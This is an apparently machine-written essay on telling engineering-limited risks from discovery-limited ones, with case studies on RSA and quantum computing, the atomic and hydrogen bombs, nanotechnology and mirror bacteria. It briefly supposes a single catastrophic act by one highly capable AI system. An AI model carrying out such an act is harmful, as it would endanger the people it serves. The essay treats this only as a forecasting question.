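# Risks that wait on engineering and risks that wait on a discovery: how to argue, forecast and weigh evidence for each

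## What it means for a risk to wait on engineering or on a discovery

A technological risk is a harm that some future machine, substance or technique could cause. Such a risk waits on engineering when people already know how the dangerous thing would work but lack a version that is large, cheap or reliable enough. It waits on a discovery when at least one step depends on an idea that nobody has had. The two kinds of risk call for different forecasts and different evidence, and much of the disagreement over the dangers of artificial intelligence is about which kind it poses.

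Encryption offers a case of each. RSA, a method from 1977 that still protects much internet traffic, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy and recovering them from the product is very hard. In RSA-2048, the common version, the product has up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a procedure that would recover the primes efficiently on a quantum computer, a machine that computes with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. In the 32 years since, nobody has built one large enough. Recht (2026), a skeptic, puts the largest number anyone has factored on such a machine at 15 in *Cryptopocalypse*.

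Factoring a 617-digit number with ordinary computers waits on a discovery. Billions of these computers exist, but no published method lets them do it in any useful time, and buying more of them does not help.

Nobody has published a fast way to break RSA on an ordinary computer, but an outsider cannot tell whether anyone has one. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had told them of new findings that weaken some of the encryption people now rely on. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the NSA did not describe any particular algorithm as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Inquisitr, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math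 weaknesses*). The companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but its technology chief would not tell journalists which algorithms it affects or whether it needs a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

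### The basic terms

A *mechanism* is the chain of causes that would lead to a harm, stated precisely enough to test each link. In the quantum attack on RSA, the chain is roughly that an adversary records encrypted traffic, someone builds a large quantum computer, and the adversary runs Shor's algorithm on the public key to find the primes needed to decrypt the recording. The first link is already in place, since the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. "AI will get out of hand" is not yet a mechanism, because it has no links to test.

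An *existence proof* is a working case, natural or artificial, that shows a thing is possible without showing how to build it. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. The human brain is one for general intelligence, and some forecasters also use it to estimate roughly how much computing power a machine would need to match it. There is no public existence proof for factoring large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, and no published proof that it is impossible.

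A risk has an *engineering bottleneck* when people understand the mechanism or have demonstrated it, but have not yet solved problems of scale, cost, reliability or assembly. It has a *conceptual bottleneck* when at least one necessary step requires an idea or method that nobody has yet. Neither term describes how hard the bottleneck is to overcome. Recht doubts that anyone will build a useful quantum computer, and a person can share that doubt while agreeing that the obstacle is engineering.

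The last term, used for discoveries, is the *arrival rate* of an idea, which is the probability per year that someone finds it, given that nobody has found it yet. If the rate is a constant *p*, the chance that someone finds the idea within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 percent a year, that is about 33 percent over twenty years. A constant rate also means the idea is as likely to be found in the coming year as in any later year that begins with it still unfound. Real rates may change over time, and nobody can measure them directly.

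### One chain can contain both kinds

The labels "engineering" and "conceptual" apply to the individual links in a risk, and only by extension to the whole risk, because one risk can include both kinds of link. For example, ML-KEM and ML-DSA are two of the encryption standards that governments chose to replace RSA and withstand quantum computers. Both rest on the mathematics of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on them, found by an internal model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that even against the lowest security levels the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. No conceivable machine could perform that many. Breaking the standards this way would take both a large quantum computer, which is an engineering link, and a vastly better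 algorithm, which is a conceptual one, so the computer alone would not be enough. The cryptographers who reviewed the work expect the attack to improve, but consider it an open question whether it can improve enough.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets out a longer chain of ten events that must all happen by 2043, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened. Transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Two of the events are plainly conceptual: inventing the algorithms, at 60 percent, and inventing a way for such systems to learn faster than people do, at 40 percent. Two are mostly engineering: getting the running cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, at 16 percent, and massively expanding the supply of chips and power, at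 46 percent. Cheap, capable robots, at 60 percent, need both kinds of work. The other five events are avoiding derailment by regulation, delay caused by AI, war, pandemic and depression. The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4 percent.

The figures are personal judgments from 2023, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. The breakdown is more informative than the total. They give the two conceptual steps a combined probability of 24 percent and the two engineering steps about 7 percent, so by their estimates the missing inventions were a smaller obstacle than the engineering.

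The chain also depends on which harm one has in mind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were considering a world in which AI does ordinary work in bulk, where cost per hour is decisive. They point out that cost hardly matters for a single catastrophic act by one exceptionally capable system, because somebody need do it only once. The links about cheap running and mass production therefore don't apply to that outcome, and the remaining links are on the whole more conceptual than the full chain.

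Many harms also have more than one route. RSA could fall to a quantum computer or to a new method on ordinary computers. The chance of a single route is the product of the probabilities of its links, but each additional route raises the overall chance of harm. If two independent routes have chances of 20 and 10 percent (invented figures), the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent. A forecaster who watches only the better-understood route will underestimate the risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, describes a similar case, in which quantum computers were the great fear for encryption for decades but AI arrived first.

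### Clarke's two failures

A forerunner of this idea appears in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), by the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. The book grew out of a series of essays on the limits of technology that he began for *Playboy* in 1961. In two chapters titled "Hazards of Prophecy", Clarke looks at distinguished people who wrongly called something impossible, and sorts their errors into two classes.

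The *failure of nerve* is the more common failure. The forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not draw the conclusion that must follow from them. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reproduces the chapter, whose best example is Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer. Around the start of the twentieth century, he argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine. He allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralize gravity, might change this. But the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print, so in the terms above, he mistook an engineering bottleneck for a conceptual one.

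Clarke also cites a Professor Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that a flight to the Moon was basically impossible. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while nitroglycerine holds fewer than 1,500 calories per gram. But the fuel does not have to escape, because it can burn close to the ground and pass its energy to the payload. A tenfold shortfall therefore means only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of fuel. The rocket pioneers Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had also explained years earlier that mixtures such as kerosene and liquid oxygen hold more energy than nitroglycerine. Bickerton's error was in his model of how a rocket works, and correcting it required no new discovery.

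In a *failure of imagination* the forecaster reasons well from the available facts, but "the really vital facts are still undiscovered", and the forecaster does not admit that they might exist. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints this chapter, lightly cut. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn the chemical makeup of the heavenly bodies. Within decades he was refuted by the spectroscope, which identifies elements by the light they give off or absorb. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to work out the structure of the atom, mocked the idea of harnessing its energy. He died in 1937, and five years later physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford had not allowed for a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Uranium fission is such a reaction, and Clarke argues that after its discovery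 the rest was bound to follow, though without the war it might have taken most of a century.

Clarke is gentler with this second group, which is reasonable because nobody can blame Comte for not foreseeing the spectroscope. The complaint is that Comte said "never" when the facts supported only "not by any means now known".

The chapters have a weakness as evidence, because Clarke looked for experts who wrongly said something could not be done and did not count those who said so and were right. Clarke also sorts inventions into those people had long expected and those that surprised everyone, such as X-rays, nuclear energy and transistors. The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* observes that the sorting seems to rest on no data, only on Clarke's sense of what would have baffled a Franklin or a Leonardo. The chapters show that both failures happen to very able people, but not how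 often they happen.

### Two opposite mistakes

Both of Clarke's failures lead people to say that something will not happen. To judge risks, we also need to consider the opposite mistake, saying that something will happen when it won't.

One mistake is to assume that a risk is far away because it needs a breakthrough. Such a risk can feel remote because nobody can schedule a missing idea, but Rutherford's case shows that the idea could arrive soon. Even a modest chance of discovery each year makes an early arrival possible, and that chance can rise when more people or machines join the search. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, some of the world's leading cryptographers worried about what further advances might find.

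The opposite mistake, which Clarke illustrates, is to conclude that something is nearly here because it is physically possible. His chapter on nerve ends by saying that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it badly enough. That rule gives no dates, and in the book's introduction, which Arsov (2025) quotes at length in *Quotes*, Clarke writes, "My only concern is with what, not with when." Yet in *The Shape of the Future*, a review of the book, Crichton notes that Clarke foresaw immortality and interstellar probes within fifty years. In a talk on life in the year 2001, Clarke said that nobody knew when ultra-intelligent machines would come, then almost immediately said that they would probably come by 2001.

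Engineering can take a long time even when the principle is sound. Clarke relates that Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819 and spent a government grant of £17,000 and much of a private fortune trying to build the machine, but nobody at the time could cut gears precisely enough. More than a century passed without a full-scale machine, until fast automatic computers arrived in the 1940s. They relied on electronics, which Babbage could not have foreseen. Forecasts can also put an advance too late. A novel that Clarke wrote in 1947 put the first Moon landing in 1978, nine years after it happened.

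### Why AI is hard to place, and what to judge first

For AI, people dispute whether the risk waits on engineering or on a discovery. Most leading systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and developers have improved them largely by *scaling*, that is, by adding computing power and data to a known method. If scaling is enough to produce systems that could cause a catastrophe, the remaining obstacles are engineering; if not, at least one idea is missing. Engineers can work out from Shor's algorithm what a code-breaking machine must do, and they can count the parts they lack. Nobody has a comparable specification for general intelligence, and the brain shows only that it is possible, not how to build it. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train their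 systems, and observers may disagree about whether a given improvement is a refinement or a new idea. Engineering can also produce ideas in this field, since a larger model may discover something its builders could not, so how quickly new ideas arrive depends partly on how much money developers spend.

Someone judging a risk does best to start by writing out the mechanism and classifying each link by whether it lacks work or an idea. The forecast comes next, because its method depends on that classification. A gap in size or cost may have a trend behind it, whereas a missing idea has at most an arrival rate. The argument for the risk can be weighed only after that, and it is no stronger than its least certain necessary link. Choosing the evidence comes last, since an observation counts only toward the link it affects. If a quantum computer factored a 50-digit number next year, for example,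 the estimated chance of quantum computers breaking RSA should change a good deal, but the estimated chance of a fast classical factoring algorithm breaking it should hardly change.

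## How to tell which obstacle stands in the way

Once the causal chain is on paper, each link needs a label, and asking an expert to supply it is not enough. In 1933 two leading physicists considered the same attempts to get energy out of the atomic nucleus. Ernest Rutherford saw no way to make them pay, while Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, thought the difficulty was mainly one of aim. It is safer to ask questions whose answers other people can check. Four of them do most of the work:

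1. *Has anyone made the link work, at any scale?* A demonstration counts even if it lasts a second, loses money or involves a single atom. A computer simulation counts for less, since it contains only the physics that its programmers put in.
2. *Does a natural example exist?* If so, the link is possible under the conditions where the example occurs. The Sun proves that hydrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but not that they can do so in anything smaller than a star.
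3. *Does a measurable quantity separate today's state from the hazard?* It might be kilograms of a material, an error rate or a price. Somebody must also have a way to reduce the gap, because a shortfall that nobody knows how to reduce only restates the problem.
4. *Could a competent team write a costed plan?* The costs may turn out badly wrong. But every step has to name something to build, buy or measure, and no step can amount to "find a way".

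We can use the answers to sort links into three grades. A link is *demonstrated* if someone has made it work at some scale. It is *permitted by known physics* if nobody has made it work but a natural example or a well-tested theory implies that it can work. It is *not ruled out* if no known law forbids it and nobody can say more than that. A demonstrated link normally has an engineering bottleneck, and a link that is merely not ruled out has a conceptual one. A link in the middle grade can have either, depending on whether the remaining gap can be measured and whether there is a costed plan to close it. In 1926, for example, known physics permitted both a Moon rocket and a thinking machine, but people could have listed the parts only for the rocket.

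A grade records the state of the evidence at one date. It can change within weeks, as the history of uranium shows.

### The atomic bomb, 1933 to 1945

Nobody in 1933 doubted that atomic nuclei hold enormous energy, since radioactive elements visibly give some of it off. The doubt was whether anyone could get more energy out than they put in. In 1932, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, working in Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, a huge amount for a single atom. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If every proton carried a million electron volts, the beam used roughly six million times as much energy as the splits released.

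On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, print the whole sentence, and with its two conditions it was a sound statement about 1933. Two days later a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), left out the conditions and reported Rutherford as saying that experiments proved the hope itself to be moonshine. Lawrence called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", which would make it one of engineering. The gap between the energy put in and the energy released could be measured, but nobody had a method for closing it, and better accelerators never closed it.

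Physicists lacked a reaction that keeps itself going. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, thought of one that autumn. In his recollection *England 1933-1938* (1967), he describes pondering Rutherford's remark while walking through London. If some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, each reaction could set off more, and no accelerator would have to supply the energy. Szilard applied for patents from 1934 and assigned the chain-reaction idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he did not know which element would work. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau described the same gap in 1934. By January 1936 Rutherford was also telling an audience that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce slow ones using little energy. So Clarke is a little unfair to portray Rutherford as a man who could not imagine the answer.

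A careful forecaster in the mid-1930s could have written out the chain of steps with one missing. Physicists had demonstrated that nuclei release energy and that they can split. They had not ruled out a self-sustaining reaction, but they knew of no natural example, had no quantity to track, and had no plan except to test the elements and hope. The forecaster could reasonably have named the discovery to watch for, but not the year. Even Szilard, who most wanted the discovery, did not know it was near. He had hoped that beryllium and then indium would work, was wrong about both, and on 21 December 1938 wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

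That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to find radium, and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. When Frisch explained the idea to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools. Frisch confirmed the split by experiment on 13 January 1939. Physicists had been bombarding uranium with neutrons for more than four years and misreading the results.

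The discovery of fission supplied only half of what was missing, because a chain reaction also needs each split to release fresh neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both by then in New York, disagreed about how likely this was. By Szilard's later account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when their colleague I. I. Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard gave no figure but thought it prudent to assume that a chain reaction would happen. The two men therefore differed partly over the odds and partly over what to do at given odds, and a forecaster should keep those questions separate. The disagreement about the odds did not last long. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon's experiment, and measurements in New York and Paris that spring gave averages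 of 2 and 3.5 per fission (the correct value is about 2.5).

Between December 1938 and April 1939, the main obstacle to an atomic bomb changed from a missing discovery to an engineering problem. In February Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7 percent of the natural metal. At the end of April he told the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could devastate the surroundings of a laboratory for miles. He still did not expect a bomb, but his reason was now the difficulty of separating enough uranium-235, which he had told colleagues at Princeton on 16 April would "take the entire efforts of a country". After that, a careful forecaster could have said that a bomb was probably possible, that the obstacle was separating the uranium-235, and that the date depended on how much of it a bomb needed and how hard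 some government tried.

The lack of a known natural example is weak evidence that something is impossible when nobody has looked for one, or when the right conditions are rare. Several able people gave it too much weight. Rutherford assured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and Frisch at first thought that the existence of uranium deposits ruled out a chain reaction. But in 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium ore at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago.

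### A wrong number and a right label

It took longer to establish how large the gap was than what kind it was. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that would explode. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that it was about a pound, and that this was the only uncertain point in their argument. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives their calculated figure as about 600 grams and the modern one as about 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had overestimated how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus, and their answer was too low by a factor of about 75.

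Even so, Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound". A larger critical mass meant more separation, and so more time and money, but it required no new principle. Frisch and Peierls had said as much. Their error made the job look far too easy, since they thought that separating enough for a bomb might take only several months, but the obstacle was still one of engineering. This suggests checking any link that looks like engineering by asking whether an error of a factor of ten or a hundred in the key number would make the plan more expensive or make it unworkable.

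The memorandum led to Britain's MAUD Committee, which said it had begun with more skepticism than belief. In the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) proposed a separation plant costing about £5 million, and Imperial Chemical Industries estimated that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. On 6 November that year a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) judged that an all-out effort might produce bombs in significant quantity within three or four years. Its members put the mass of uranium-235 at between 2 and 100 kilograms, a range that included the correct value. They called the basic effect "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

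Put to the bomb at three dates, the four questions give these answers:

| | September 1933 | April 1939 | November 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown at any scale? | Single nuclei split, at a huge net loss of energy | Single uranium nuclei split and release spare neutrons | As in 1939, with better measurements |
| Natural example? | None known of a chain reaction | None known | None known |
| Measurable gap? | Yes, but no method for closing it | Amount of separated uranium-235, with the target unknown | 2 to 100 kilograms needed, traces in hand |
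| Costed plan? | No | No | Yes |
| Bottleneck | Conceptual | Engineering | Engineering |

Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three years and eight months after the Academy's estimate. The Academy's committee was much less accurate about the cost. It had expected a separation plant to cost up to $100 million and everything else perhaps $30 million, but the whole project cost about $2 billion. The New Mexico device used plutonium, an element nobody had identified when Frisch and Peierls wrote, so a second route to a bomb had opened in the meantime. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used uranium-235.

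### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a harder case because in 1949 it looked like an engineering problem. Fermi had suggested in 1942 that a fission bomb might ignite fusion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. The physicist Edward Teller had championed the resulting design, later called the Classical Super, for years at Los Alamos. Fusion was known to power the stars, the fission bomb existed, and deuterium was cheap. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the U.S. government asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the weapon at high priority.

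The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, estimated on 30 October that an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The members opposed building it, largely on moral grounds, so they had no reason to inflate the figure. An official memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* gives much the same odds and a minimum development time of three years.

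The rest of the committee's report reads less like an engineering assessment. Its list of necessary steps includes a supply of tritium (a rare and radioactive form of hydrogen), the engineering of promising designs, and tests, but also theoretical studies to reduce "the very great uncertainties still inherent" in how the weapon would behave. The members declined to give odds for any particular design and wrote that the design was clearly too vague for a cost estimate. A less careful estimate, in a supporter's letter in the State Department's published records for 1949, puts the cost at only $200 million or $300 million. Nobody had a working design at the time, so that figure doesn't count as a costed plan.

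The need for an actual test does not show that the hydrogen bomb's obstacle was conceptual. The committee pointed out that only a test could settle whether a hydrogen bomb design worked, but the MAUD Committee had said almost the same about the uranium bomb, whose principle nobody could test on a small scale. The uncertainty about the uranium bomb was mainly over a quantity, while for the Super it was over whether the reaction would keep going at all.

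President Truman ordered full-scale work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and one assistant found that Teller's design would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. That summer Fermi and Ulam found that the main reaction would probably die out. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) that by then "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He gave a good description of a conceptual bottleneck at a 1954 hearing, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, when he said that adding more people between January 1950 and early 1951 could not have produced more progress because they would have had nothing fruitful to work on.

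The missing idea arrived in early 1951. Ulam proposed a new kind of design in February, Teller added a crucial element, and they wrote a joint report dated 9 March. Chadwick (2026) notes in *The spark of the Super* that the technical details remain classified, but the argument here doesn't depend on them. In June the advisory committee met with the laboratory's scientists at Princeton, and those present unanimously favored going ahead. Oppenheimer later testified that the program in 1951 was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it. Engineering began in October, and the device exploded on 1 November 1952, less than 20 months after the report. The work could go this fast because the fission bombs, the staff and the first high-speed computers were already available, a situation forecasters call an overhang.

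The committee's forecast therefore came true in three years, but with a different design from the one then under consideration. The word "imaginative" suggests that its members had allowed for this. Still, one success is weak evidence on whether 50 percent was the right figure. A forecaster who had used the four questions in 1949 would have graded fusion itself as demonstrated, because physicists had fused deuterium nuclei in accelerators as early as 1934. The same forecaster would have graded a fusion weapon as not ruled out. The obstacle was conceptual, so any probability of success had to include a guess about how soon someone would have the necessary idea.

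### Was the idea of 1951 hard to find?

Bethe and Teller, who were both there, disagreed about how large the missing idea had been. Bethe credited Teller with a stroke of genius and compared its unpredictability, though not its importance, with that of relativity theory. He thought harder work would probably not have brought it sooner. Teller replied in August 1952 that the invention was "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946" (quoted in Gorelik, 2020, *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*). In 1954 he testified that if Los Alamos had gone after the problem as originally planned, the country would have had the bomb in 1947.

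Each view suited the politics of the person who held it. Bethe was defending the laboratory against accusations of delay and arguing that the Soviet Union would not easily find the same design. Teller believed that the United States had wasted years and that the Soviets might be ahead.

The Soviet history somewhat supports Teller's view. Andrei Sakharov reached the same idea independently about three years later. Gorelik points out that in both countries the idea came only after scientists had given up on the old design. The Americans dropped it in 1950 and had the new design about a year later, while the Soviets dropped it at the end of 1953 and had the new design within a few months. This suggests that a strong team could find the idea once it stopped working on the wrong design. But Sakharov's group had an advantage over Teller and Ulam, because an American test had by then shown that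 some design worked.

In 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on an early form of a key element of the hydrogen bomb, but the theorist in charge of the Soviet copy of the Super did not see its potential. A group can have an idea on paper and not know how to use it. A forecaster who asks whether anybody "has" an idea should therefore check whether someone can use it to write a plan.

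### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is less settled than either bomb, because we already know how work on the bombs turned out. In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building things with *molecular assemblers*. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) describes these as devices that position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions. Drexler warned that an assembler that could also copy itself might spread out of control.

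Drexler defended the proposal with a method he called exploratory engineering. The engineer uses only well-established physics to design a machine that nobody can yet build, and leaves safety margins large enough to absorb modest errors in the analysis. The engineer then concludes that the machine would work if it existed. In this report's terms, the method is meant to raise a link from "not ruled out" to "permitted by known physics". It does not show how to make the first machine or when that will happen.

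The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he argued that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". Because any manipulator's fingers are made of atoms, he said, not enough of them would fit around the reaction, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that no serious proposal used such fingers. Living cells already build proteins to exact patterns with ribosomes, molecular machines that bring the right pieces together and let chemistry join them.

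The two men then debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Smalley granted that an assembler could use something like enzymes or ribosomes to do precise chemistry, but he used this to raise a new objection, that such molecules work in water and so cannot make the many materials, such as steel or crystalline silicon, that do not form there. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presents what Smalley granted as agreement with Drexler. Drexler answered the objection by saying that the proposed machines would instead guide reactive molecules together mechanically in a vacuum. Smalley thought this ignored how much of a reaction depends on the surrounding atoms, which a mechanical arm would not control.

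That exchange shows the limits of an existence proof. The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can build complicated products from a pattern, but it works in water, uses a small set of building blocks and makes only protein. Drexler's machines were to build stiff, diamond-like structures without water, so the ribosome is at most an encouraging analogy for them.

Some of the links were already working when the two men argued. In 1989 IBM researchers had used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. But moving atoms on a cold surface is a long way from building a solid machine part, and nobody had a measure of the remaining progress needed or a costed plan for a general assembler. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates and speeds that such systems might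 attain. General-purpose assemblers therefore fall between "permitted by known physics" and "not ruled out", and the bottleneck is conceptual in either case.

Drexler's supporters sometimes treated the lack of a refutation as stronger evidence than it is. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that is right, it shows only that his version had not been ruled out. Smalley was trying to prove it impossible, which is much harder than showing that there was no known route to it. A reader worried about runaway assemblers in 2003 mainly needed to know whether anyone could describe the steps from existing tools to the first assembler, and the debate offered little on that question.

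### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each major type, including proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to make such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, argues that immune defenses and natural predators depend heavily on molecular shape and might fail against a mirror organism, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The group thought that making one was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances.

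Making a mirror bacterium and predicting what it would do are separate parts of the chain, and they get different grades. For making it, ordinary bacteria are an almost perfect existence proof, because at the scale of chemistry the laws of physics work the same way for molecules and their mirror images. A mirror cell in mirror surroundings would live just as its natural counterpart does. Chemists have also made mirror versions of some individual biological molecules. But when the warning appeared, nobody had assembled even an ordinary bacterium from nonliving parts, and nobody had a costed plan for a mirror one. Known physics therefore permits this link, but the bottleneck is still partly conceptual. The case is stronger than the assembler's because natural bacteria provide a working original.

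The harm is harder to assess. There are no natural mirror organisms to observe, and a mirror bacterium would have to feed where most nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who gave the warning argue that there are enough nutrients without handedness to sustain it, and that experiments with mirror molecules show weaker immune responses. As of 2026, the warning still rests on such inferences from parts to a whole organism. The obvious test would be to make the organism, which the group wants to prevent. Much of the discussion since has therefore been about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and making single molecules is far from making a cell.

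The grades support only the claim that no known principle prevents making mirror bacteria and that their effects could be very bad. Someone can therefore accept the warning without believing that mirror bacteria will be made soon. How much caution is justified depends on the size of the possible loss as well as on the grades.

### How a wrong label shows itself

When people mistake a missing idea for an engineering problem, they tend to meet a last difficulty that keeps returning. This happened with the Classical Super for most of a decade. Chadwick recounts that calculations, first on desk machines and later on electronic computers, kept showing that it would fail. None of these results proved that every version must fail, so each could be mistaken for one more difficulty to work around. Bohr noticed a similar pattern in January 1936, when he remarked that the more physicists learned, the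 more remote practical nuclear energy seemed. He was right about the reactions they then knew. The pattern was good evidence that an idea was missing, but physicists could not tell from it that the idea would arrive within three years.

Sound engineering projects also run into repeated problems, so such problems don't prove that an idea is missing. In March 1952, an unforeseen difficulty forced a major redesign of the hydrogen device, as late as the November test date allowed. The designers solved it with methods they already had and kept the date. Writing down in advance which problem should be the last, and what solving it should take, helps distinguish an engineering problem from a missing idea. If people solve that problem and the effect still doesn't appear, or if each study makes the goal look further away, the engineering label is probably wrong.

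The opposite mistake is to think an obstacle requires a new principle when money and staff can overcome it. In 1939 many physicists thought it was practically impossible to separate uranium-235. Peierls published a paper on critical mass that year partly because separating a useful amount seemed so improbable. But two years later the Academy's committee considered centrifuges and diffusion through porous barriers adequate for the job. Both methods relied on familiar physics, and the wartime plants mainly needed size, precision and an enormous amount of work.

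If nobody has overcome an obstacle, that means little unless we know how hard people have tried. In March 1939, after Fermi briefed officers and scientists in Washington, the US Navy offered $1,500 for uranium research. Szilard had to borrow $2,000 from a friend to rent the radium for the experiment that detected neutrons from uranium fission. If researchers had failed to separate uranium on budgets like those, their failure would not have shown that they needed a new idea.

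## Forecasting a hazard that waits only on engineering

When the remaining steps toward a hazard need only greater scale, lower cost or better reliability, a forecaster can calculate a date. The forecaster identifies the quantity that has to improve, measures how far it is from the level at which harm becomes possible, finds out how fast it has been improving, and widens the estimate to allow for delay.

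### The arithmetic of a gap

If the quantity doubles at a steady pace, the time left is

years = doubling time × log₂(required ÷ available)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. A machine that needs a thousand times as many parts as the best existing one is about ten doublings away, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or about ten years at one doubling a year. If someone finds a way to do the job with a tenth of the parts, the gap shrinks to a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, and the forecast date moves 3.3 years earlier. For a price that has to fall, the forecaster divides the current price by the target and counts the halvings needed to reach it.

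When the gap is wide, the doubling time matters more than the exact requirement. Getting the requirement wrong by a factor of two moves the forecast date by only one doubling time. But if forecasters assume a doubling time of 12 months when it is really 18, they will predict that a hazard fifteen years away will arrive in ten.

The formula also needs a trend, and in November 1941 there was none for separated uranium-235. Laboratories had only traces of it, and the US government funded a single project to go from those to the kilograms a bomb needed. For a crash program like that, a costed plan is a better guide than extrapolating a trend.

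### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Wright's law, an older alternative from 1936, relates progress to production instead of time. The cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that percentage were 20 (an invented figure), a tenfold fall in cost would take a little over ten doublings.

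The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law could matter for a hazard, because under Wright's law halting production would also stop costs from falling. But it is hard to see in the historical data, because the two laws predict the same cost curve when production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than Moore's. When one law's forecast is badly wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction.

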